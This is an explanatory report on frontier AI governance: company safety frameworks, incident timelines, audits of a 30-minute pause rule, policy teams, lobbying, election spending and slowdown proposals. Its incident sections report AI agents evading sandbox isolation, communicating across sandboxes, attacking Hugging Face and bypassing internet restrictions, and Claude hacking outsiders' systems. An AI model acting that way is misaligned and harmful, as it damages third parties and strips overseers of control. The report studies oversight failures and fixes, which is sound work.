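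Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored what the frameworks contain and not what companies do, so their scores would underrate a company that tests thoroughly but writes little down and overrate one with strong promises but poor practices. The scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which could raise or lower the company's score because it dropped the pause commitment but added Risk Reports and outside review. The researchers warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards slip across the industry. Two months later, Anthropic formally included that kind of comparison in its policy.

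A newer outside assessment covers only Anthropic. In October 2026, according to thezvi, METR questioned the methods behind the company's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during tests of the agents' hacking ability. The attack shows how decisions can go wrong long before a release. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's own disclosures.

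| Date (2026) | What had happened | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | A team noticed that agents working in separate sandboxes were communicating with each other | It did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI patched the server |
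| 7 July | The fix was in place | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| Later in July | The agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend | OpenAI did not realize for a week that its models were responsible |
| 21 July | Hugging Face had already made the attack public | OpenAI disclosed its part in it |

There is no public sign that the SAG, the leadership or the SSC took part in any of the decisions before the attack. The people responding to the alerts seem to have made those decisions. OpenAI's framework describes in some detail how to approve a model for release, but these models were still in testing, and the urgent decision was whether to stop a test already running.

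The mistake in May is the easiest to excuse. AI agents often do odd things, and one employee said related incidents had "been happening for a while". This repetition made each new incident look more normal, but it should also have worried the company more. By 7 July, the case for waiting was much stronger. Staff had seen agents evade their isolation, connected suspicious activity to the tests and watched an internal server crash. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests.

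Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack, and OpenAI's own record supports the campaigners on this point. California has since sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety.

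On the day of its disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced a review under the SSC. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had been helping OpenAI since early in its response. OpenAI also worked with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, on an outside assessment of the models' behavior. The review gave the committee a clear role in finding out what had gone wrong, though it had apparently played no part in the decision to carry on.

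### OpenAI's pauses and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August. It extended its monitoring to many more tests and training runs, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

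One new rule addressed the decision that staff got wrong in June and July. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under this rule, the responders in June would have had to show that the agents were harmless, whereas at the time they only had to decide that stopping was not required.

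On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run failed to stop automatically and that staff were confused about whether they should stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged an alert. OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that the monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded.

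OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI has since built a central "Control Room" that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This fixes the slow shutdown process, but somebody still has to give the order, and in September the staff weren't sure whether they should.

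Both pauses came after something went wrong, though OpenAI also attributed the August pause to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI's decision to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, may be better evidence of caution, because the company says it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. It has not said who insisted on the delay.

OpenAI had promised to review its written framework at least once a year and to update it before any model reached Critical. When Not For Private Gain looked in September, OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical but had not changed the text since April 2025. It had announced in August that it would revise the framework. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to comply with laws and mainly covers models that the company has released.

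In November, OpenAI gave METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These assessors can tell the public what they find, but OpenAI still decides whether to continue a run.

### How an internal audit would check one control

Internal auditors could test whether OpenAI's staff follow the 30-minute rule. The auditors report to the board, so a manager who broke a rule cannot simply suppress their findings. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on internal audit.

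*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the people and committees in charge. An audit of the model gives the most direct evidence about its dangers, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay a release and soon goes out of date. Auditing the decision process is cheaper, and the results stay useful for longer.

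An audit of the 30-minute rule could go like this:

1. The auditors read the written rule and find out who may order a stop. If the answer is unclear, they already have their first finding.
2. They collect every alert from July to September from the monitoring system itself. If they relied on a list from the safety team, someone could leave out an embarrassing case.
3. For each top-priority alert, they compare the time when the system paged staff with the time when staff cleared the alert or stopped the run. If the alert of 20 September belonged in that category, it fails by about two hours.
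4. They interview the people on duty, who explain that the automatic stop had failed and that they were unsure whether to step in. The instructions therefore need fixing as well as the software.
5. They report the failure to the board, with the name of the manager who must fix it and a deadline.
6. After the deadline, they set off a test alert without warning and time the response.

Auditors would need monitoring logs and staff interviews for this, as well as policy documents. Gomez and colleagues point out that wider access also creates a security risk. They see advantages in a mixed team, with a chief auditor inside the company and specialists from outside. An annual audit would probably be too slow, because they estimate roughly 110 days between major model releases, and three models could come out between audits.

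Anthropic's policy provides for regular internal reviews and, about once a year, an outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. Because the outside review covers only procedure, it could establish that Amodei received the right report on the hospital model, but not whether he was right to release the model.

Someone on the board still has to read the auditors' findings and act on them. Fan and Nguyen's proposal for mandatory board safety committees would give that job to particular directors. But OpenAI already had the SSC in June 2026, and the committee may never have heard about the earlier containment failures. A law that only required a committee would probably not have changed the decision to resume testing on 7 July. Such a law would do more good if it also required auditors to report serious incidents directly to the committee within days, and executives to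 explain in writing why they had carried on.

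## What do policy teams do, and whom do they answer to?

Policy staff help write their company's own rules and tell governments which rules the company would like to see in law. They mostly answer to senior executives and, through them, to the chief executive. Government officials usually know less about the newest models than these staff do, so they rely on people whose employer has a lot to gain or lose from the officials' decisions.

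### Who runs policy at each company

Chris Lehane leads Global Affairs, OpenAI's main policy organization. Lapowsky's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* follows Lehane's career from the Clinton White House to political campaigns for Airbnb and the cryptocurrency industry. He took over OpenAI's policy work in August 2024 from Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official. Ann O'Leary, once chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has since joined as vice president of global policy.

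Global Affairs grew in 2026. By May OpenAI had a new Washington office, where Lehane gave an interview for Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026). In September OpenAI hired three people for state policy work, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). Jessica Schumer, who covers the Northeast, had led Amazon's public policy work in New York and is the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who covers the Southeast, came from Meta and had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House. Thomas MacLellan handles state cyber defence.

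OpenAI also has specialists in national security. Caroline Zier, who leads its work on limits for military AI, last served in government as deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In November OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as an adviser.

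Some policy work happens outside Global Affairs. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a small new team called Strategic Futures, which reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, had a research team of about a dozen people in August, according to Mint's *OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, highlights the skill set needed to work*. Lehane ran communications for the ten months it had no permanent head. Jill Hazelbaker, hired to lead it, was to start in early December and report to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026).

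Anthropic reorganized its policy work in March 2026. It put Sarah Heck, formerly of the payments company Stripe and the White House National Security Council, in charge of Public Policy, and said it would open its first Washington office that spring. At the same time it created the Anthropic Institute, a research unit led by co-founder Jack Clark. The Decoder put the institute's staff at around 30. Clark still led the institute when the company listed in November, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026).

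Google, Meta and Microsoft had large policy departments long before they built frontier models, and AI is only one of the subjects those departments cover. In 2025 Kent Walker ran both legal and policy work for Google and its parent, and Google DeepMind had its own policy staff. Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, took over Meta's global affairs in January 2025. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, oversees legal and policy staff and helps lead the company's council on responsible AI. Microsoft's responsible AI staff, unlike its policy staff, mostly apply the company's internal rules. It is hard to count the people who work on AI policy at these three companies, because the same staff may also work on other subjects, such as privacy.

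### What the staff do

If a developer decided to give the hospital model to security teams now and to the public a month later, its policy staff would brief health and cybersecurity officials before the news came out. Other briefings are much more general. In June 2026 Chatterji told central bankers at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal that OpenAI's newest models did a set of office tasks at least as well as people in about 80% of cases, according to ECO's *IA faz tarefas de escritório melhor que humanos em 80% dos casos* (2026). The tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or building a cash-flow model, came from an OpenAI test that began with 44 occupations. Chatterji pointed out that they were selected tasks and not whole jobs.

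The developer might also want government experts to test the hospital model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Policy staff, with help from lawyers and engineers, are the obvious people to negotiate what the testers may see, how long they have and whether they can publish.

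The month's delay would achieve little without rules on who may use the model and for what. The rules would need to let a hospital's security staff use it to attack their own network, for example, but not anyone else's. In July 2026, OpenAI published rules of this kind for its military work. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI's Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

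Policy and research staff can also advise on a model's release. Anthropic (2026) cites cyber threat analyses that contributed to Project Glasswing, the programme for the limited release of Mythos. At OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. Robinson quit in October 2026, calling the company's culture broken.

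Much of the remaining work is ordinary politics. When governments ask for comments on a planned policy, the team writes the company's response. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. According to Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, the company asked the government to override state AI laws and let AI learn from copyrighted material. When legislators want to hear from the company, policy staff prepare the witness. Makanju sat behind Sam Altman at a Senate hearing in May 2023, where Altman proposed that the government license developers of large language models. He has since backed away from the idea.

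A policy team's daily work is usually routine. OpenAI's *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs* (2026) describes a job in San Francisco or Washington that the company was hiring for in June 2026. The new manager would follow legislative trends, set out decisions and trade-offs, and learn from the safety and product teams how OpenAI's safeguards work in order to explain them to policymakers. AI safety was to be "one central part" of the job.

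### Representing the company and studying it

Government relations staff represent the company. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *US Executive Branch Lead, Global Affairs* describes the team's aim as shaping policy so that it "aligns with and supports our mission". Someone in that job can be honest and well informed, but nobody should expect them to volunteer that a competitor's safeguards are better.

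Policy researchers are supposed to find out what is true and publish it, even if it is awkward for their employer. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, for example, asked Claude users what they wanted from AI and what they feared. Nearly 81,000 people took part, and the team published the results in March 2026. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes using such findings to change how Claude behaves.

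The difference matters most when a company has to explain its own failures. One of Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic, reproduced by thezvi, concerns a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders' systems. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a "misconfiguration" and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this account. The people who wrote the letter may have believed the explanation, but a researcher making the same claim would normally have published the evidence, and other researchers could have found the mistake sooner.

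It can be hard to tell whether a finding is awkward for the company. Chatterji's 80% figure is worrying for office workers, but it is also good advertising for ChatGPT. A study showing that companies gained little from buying AI would be much better evidence of independence, because it wouldn't help sell AI.

### Anthropic's research institute and OpenAI's political organization

Anthropic has separated its researchers from its lobbyists. The Institute combined three existing teams:

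- the Frontier Red Team, which looks for the limits of what models can do, including in hacking
- Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI
- Economic Research, which tracks effects on jobs and the wider economy

It also hired outsiders, including Matt Botvinick, a former Google DeepMind research director, to study AI and the rule of law. Its staff work inside a frontier developer, so they can see data that academics cannot. Anthropic promises they will report "candidly" on what they learn. Heck's team, by contrast, works on subjects where the company already has a position, such as export controls and who pays for data centres' electricity.

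The separation is less clear at the top. Clark was policy director at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and he still argues for the company in public. He gave the interview in WYSO's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) in September 2026, while Dario Amodei was calling for AI companies to coordinate the pace of development. Clark called the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "a scary scenario" and argued that one company could not solve the problem by slowing down. He also said that Anthropic had slowed down several times, but did not say what it had slowed, when or for how long. The head of a research institute ought to be able to answer those questions, or explain why he can't. Clark pointed out that no third party can validate what the companies say.

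Clark has more protection than an ordinary head of research. He has a vote in Founder LLC, so an executive annoyed by his team's findings would have trouble pushing him aside. But he isn't independent of Anthropic, because as a founder he has more reason than most researchers to want the company to succeed.

OpenAI's Global Affairs organization is openly political. Lehane promotes OpenAI's AI policy views much as a candidate promotes a platform. In May 2026, for example, he suggested that governments and AI companies had become so dependent on each other that they might need a new public-private body to manage AI. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) acknowledges that companies building AI have a responsibility to be clear about their positions and how they advocate for them.

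One advantage of this design is that a senator who meets Lehane knows he represents OpenAI, whereas the same senator might treat an Anthropic economist as a neutral expert. The disadvantage is that a political organization has little reason to look for problems that would make its own work harder. OpenAI needs somebody else to look for them, and Strategic Futures and the economists are the most likely candidates.

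In *That Untravell'd World*, the Hyperdimensional newsletter post announcing his new job, Ball says his team works on both legislative proposals and OpenAI's internal governance, which is an unusual combination. Doing both could make the team's proposals more practical, because the people drafting a law on, say, stopping dangerous training runs would know about any problems OpenAI had stopping its own. It could also tempt them to propose only what OpenAI already does.

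### How one document reached the public

Companies usually publish policy documents under their own name without saying who wrote or changed them. The Anthropic Institute's research agenda of 7 May 2026 is easier to trace than most because Anthropic named some of the people it consulted. The table separates the published steps from what can only be inferred.

| Step | What happened | Public or inferred |
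| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the subjects | Anthropic announced the Institute's broad subjects in March | Public |
| Drafting the questions | The research teams probably suggested questions in their own fields, since the agenda links particular sections to them | Inferred |
| Consultation | The Institute developed the agenda with the Long-Term Benefit Trust and staff across the company | Public, but not what anybody changed |
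| Approval | Clark presumably approved the text, perhaps after lawyers and communications staff had read it | Inferred |
| Publication | Anthropic published the agenda and invited comments | Public |
| Paying for outside work | In July Anthropic set out priorities for a $200 million fund for research on AI's economic effects | Public, though its connection to the agenda is inferred |

Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) lists the fund's priorities, which include how AI affects workers within companies and how to help people through the changes AI causes.

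Some of the questions in the May agenda could have uncomfortable answers. The Institute wants to know whether AI companies and governments could together control how quickly AI spreads through each part of the economy, as central banks use interest rates to control inflation. It also proposes to study how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, to test how company leaders and boards make decisions. If such a drill showed that Anthropic's own board reacted too slowly, publishing the result would take some courage. The approval step would matter much more for a finding like that than for an agenda, which only shows what researchers hope to study.

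Documents that policy teams write for governments are often harder to trace. Anthropic shared a draft AI bill with Congress in 2026, and the public learned its contents only through a leak.

### Can policy staff disagree with their employer?

Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI in October 2024 shows two ways policy researchers can lose their independence. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he describes his work as advising OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. He wanted more freedom to publish, and complained that the limits on his research had "become too much". He also thought working at OpenAI had biased his research, according to Business Insider. Better publication rules could fix the first problem but would do little about the bias, because people can adopt their colleagues' assumptions without being told to.

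Brundage's AGI Readiness team had the job of asking whether OpenAI was ready for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was breaking up the team and moving its members to other teams, with the economists going to Chatterji. Many of the members stayed at OpenAI.

Lapowsky cites a December 2025 WIRED report that at least two other researchers had left OpenAI's economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that OpenAI was stifling the team, which he thought was turning into an advocacy arm. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, replied that the team did "rigorous analysis". She credited Lehane with pushing to hire Chatterji, and said his view was that OpenAI must be "first to truth and come with solutions".

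That reply doesn't fully answer Cunningham's complaint. A team can publish only rigorous studies and still mislead people if the company decides which ones to publish. Mint reports that Chatterji expects his researchers to find important questions themselves, which is a good sign, but Cunningham was worried about what happened once researchers had an answer. A public list of the studies OpenAI had started, including any it later dropped, would do more to settle this argument than either side's description of the team.

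OpenAI staff have sometimes openly disagreed with the company. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while some of its employees signed an open letter to Newsom supporting the bill. Kwon told staff they could sign. A former employee told Lapowsky that the policy operation had become "like a bulldog, attacking bills that people actually supported". OpenAI said it had come out against the bill before Lehane officially took over policy, and that it values technical advice when forming its positions. The episode suggests that employees could speak freely but had little influence on the company's position.

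Ball negotiated his independence before joining OpenAI and would not have taken the job without it. Nobody at the company has to approve what he writes in his newsletter, in his forthcoming book or on X, and he can publicly disagree with the company. He expects to say less about lawsuits, future products and other confidential plans. His team's blog has similar freedom, at least formally. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opens with a notice that posts reflect their authors' views and not OpenAI's positions.

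These are better terms than most corporate policy staff get, but they protect Ball's freedom to give opinions more than his freedom to disclose evidence. He could write that OpenAI should test its models for longer. If he learned from an internal document that it had cut a particular test short, confidentiality might prevent him from saying so, even though that information would be far more useful to the public. He also took the job partly on the understanding that he and OpenAI share many goals, and he doesn't expect to disagree starkly with it, so he may rarely use his freedom to disagree.

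Staff who report to an executive can still give honest advice in private. A chief executive who wants to avoid an expensive mistake has good reason to listen, and an adviser who understands the business may be more persuasive than an outsider. But if the executive rejects the advice, a policy adviser normally has to accept the decision, leak or resign, whereas an internal auditor can go to the board. Brundage at least had contact with OpenAI's board as part of his job.

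The Anthropic Institute may come closest to having such a route. Anthropic expects the Institute's research to become an important source of information for the Trust. If the Frontier Red Team thought the hospital model was too dangerous to release and Amodei disagreed, its findings could give the trustees a reason to step in. It isn't clear whether the researchers could send those findings directly to the trustees or would have to go through Clark. Anthropic could settle this with a short written rule that lets the researchers send findings to the trustees without anyone's permission.

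## How do the companies try to shape AI law?

AI companies lobby officials, work through trade associations, pay for research and advertising, and put money into elections. Their chief executives also publish essays and negotiate with the White House in person. Registered lobbying is the easiest of these to track because companies must report it to Congress every quarter, but it is a small part of the total. Anthropic gave one election group about seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

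### What the lobbying reports contain

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent a record amount on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. The table combines the disclosures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) with the half-year totals in Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). The figures for early 2025 are estimates based on the growth Fakti reports.

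| Company | All of 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | July to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $1.76 million | A little over $1.1 million | $2.22 million | $1.53 million |
| Anthropic | $0.72 million | A little over $1.2 million | $3.53 million | $2.11 million |

Anthropic registered to lobby only in 2023. In the third quarter of that year, Meta spent $5.1 million on lobbying, Amazon $4.3 million, Google $3 million and Microsoft $2.3 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Google still usually spends over $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million. Anthropic now spends about as much per quarter as Microsoft does when its spending is low. The older companies also lobby on taxes, privacy and competition, and their totals don't show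 how much they spend on AI.

The subjects listed in Anthropic's lobbying filings include children's online safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI's include copyright, security tests for frontier models, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. But as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, readers cannot tell from a listed subject whether the company supported or opposed a particular clause, or from the sum spent whether it got the outcome it wanted.

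The federal lobbying totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also leave out lobbying of state legislatures, which have passed most of the AI laws so far. Trade associations report their spending under their own names, and a company can oppose a bill through a group such as TechNet without signing a letter itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, said it would talk to governments but not lobby. The federal totals also exclude research grants. Anthropic's $200 million fund for economic research gives economists a reason to stay on good terms with the company, though it may well pay for findings the company dislikes.

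In Europe, companies declare their yearly lobbying costs in the EU's transparency register. In October 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported declared costs of about €10 million for Meta, €7 million each for Microsoft and Amazon, and €4.5 million for Google. These figures, too, cover lobbying on all subjects, not only AI.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

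Much larger sums went to super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 to support candidates who want one national set of AI rules instead of differing state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that, by the group's own count, it raised $125 million in its first months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and their firm also contributed. The network has one arm for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run issue ads without naming its donors.

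Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Its fundraising arm had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic gave company money, whereas OpenAI's president donated his own.

Meta set up two committees of its own for state races, one of them only for California. The national one pledged "tens of millions" of dollars, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett's *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025). The results for the other two groups are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

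| Group | Main backers | Spending | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | The Brockmans, Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races then undecided |
| Public First | Anthropic and AI safety advocates | Over $63 million | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |
| Meta's committees | Meta | Tens of millions pledged | Backed candidates for state office, whom the counts for Congress leave out |

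Leading the Future's better win rate means little because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Most of its riskier candidates lost. It spent more than $4 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which usually votes Republican, and she lost. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law.

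The groups fought each other most directly over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep him out of Congress, and Public First spent $15 million to get him in. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June despite the larger spending on his side. But a campaign like this may work without changing many votes, because other state legislators now know that sponsoring an AI bill could bring $8 million of advertising against them. Election results would not show how many bills were never introduced for that reason.

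Voters' dislike of AI limited what the money could do. The Intercept's analysis of election records, as described by HR NEWS, found that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and then largely stopped spending, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested races in the general election. In September, Brockman reportedly backed out of giving another $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

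### Four fights over state law

California's SB 1047, in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. SB 53, a year later, was a milder bill about publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, and New York's RAISE Act ended up similar to SB 53. The fourth fight is over preemption, or whether Congress should stop states from passing such laws.

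| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed, September 2024) | Opposed it and argued that Congress should regulate instead | Asked for amendments, then wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs |
| SB 53 (signed, September 2025) | Did not endorse it, and asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | Endorsed it three weeks before the governor signed |
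| RAISE Act (signed, December 2025) | Welcomed the final version but still wanted a federal law | Criticized an early version as too broad, then welcomed the final one |
| Federal limits on state laws | Asked the White House for them in March 2025 | Opposed a ten-year ban in 2025 and accepts only narrow limits |

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. In 2025, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed for the ten-year ban on state AI rules, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

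Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but the bill was less of a burden on the company than it might seem, because Anthropic already published a safety framework. SB 1047 would have required more, and Anthropic supported it much more hesitantly. In July 2024, the company wanted the bill changed so that the state could not penalize a developer before any harm had happened.

Anthropic has since moved a long way towards stricter rules. In June 2026 Dario Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for independent testing and said that preemption "should be surgical", limited to the safety functions that a federal law covers. Developers would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, and a rating and assignment system would keep them from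 choosing a lenient evaluator. By November Amodei wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas.

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation twice. In 2023 it argued in *Governance of superintelligence* for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems. In March 2025 it offered the US government cooperation in exchange for relief from regulation. By the end of 2026 it was asking for limits again.

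### The proposals to slow down

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that developers had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He had come to this view because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

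Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would let such evaluators in too. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea, but Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would be a much smaller change, because a company's own staff could still use a withheld model, including to develop the next one.

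On 29 September executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an agreement at the White House, promising internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump, who dismisses talk of AI's danger to humanity as a hoax, called the deal "morally binding". It has no legal force, so it was easy for Trump, who doesn't want new laws, to offer.

Amodei published a more detailed plan on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set out its five parts, which would apply only to frontier companies:

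- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a release, a training run or internal use
- evaluators inside every frontier company
- a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model may help build later frontier models, except for safety work
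- capability thresholds that a developer may not pass unless its safety measures have improved to match

The fifth part matters most for the overall pace but is the least detailed, because Amodei gives no figures and would leave the thresholds to an expert agency.

Altman and Brockman made their own proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people, and for developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity (how poorly a model predicts text) alongside other tests, and has started to publish its own figures. Perplexity depends on which text the model predicts, so companies would first have to agree on a common test.

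The other chief executives have been less specific. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was no way forward without regulation.

Some critics think even Amodei's plan is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei never explains how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't build such AI safely. The newsletter also warns that companies could game mandatory risk reports, and notes that Anthropic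 already wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another for its real decisions. It adds that embedded evaluators have not received quite the access the companies promised.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the industry they are supposed to restrain. Since 2025, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, has accused Anthropic of seeking it. His main argument is that a giant company can spread the cost of audits and evaluators over large sales, while a start-up can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that Amodei's preferred evaluators are too close to his company. METR, for example, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder is married to Anthropic's president and now works there.

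Amodei responds to concerns about cost by saying that small companies would be exempt. The exemption would help most start-ups, but a company would face the full cost just as it was about to catch up with Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it. A speed limit could preserve Anthropic's lead, or it could shrink that lead if only the most advanced model triggered a wait and everyone else could keep going. It is hard to know which company would gain until someone specifies the thresholds.

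Two of Amodei's other positions fit badly with the charge. He opposes broad federal preemption, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have complied with AI regulation. These positions expose Anthropic to more laws and legal claims. A company that wanted protection would normally ask for a single federal rulebook and immunity from lawsuits for companies that follow it.

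In September, Sacks proposed his own test, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI set the pace, so they should slow down without asking for anything in return. At the time, none of the companies had named a model it would delay. OpenAI's 11-day pause later that month followed a security failure. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model from November to January is better evidence of restraint because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. But outsiders can't check whether the company would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

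Anthropic also waits 14 days before letting each new model do research on improving later ones, much less than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require. The shorter wait is what one would expect from a company that fears losing ground if it waits alone, and it shows that Anthropic will give up only so much ground for the sake of restraint.

The timing of this has made people suspicious. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) pointed to the approaching elections and stock market listings, and quoted Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, saying that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as military uses of AI. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for years, which is true, and its listing can't explain Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony.

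A company's motives are usually mixed, so the most useful evidence of them is whether it supports rules that would hurt its own business. Suppose Congress were voting on a 90-day delay in releasing models that can break into hospitals' computers. Support from a developer about to release such a model would be much more convincing than support from one three months behind.

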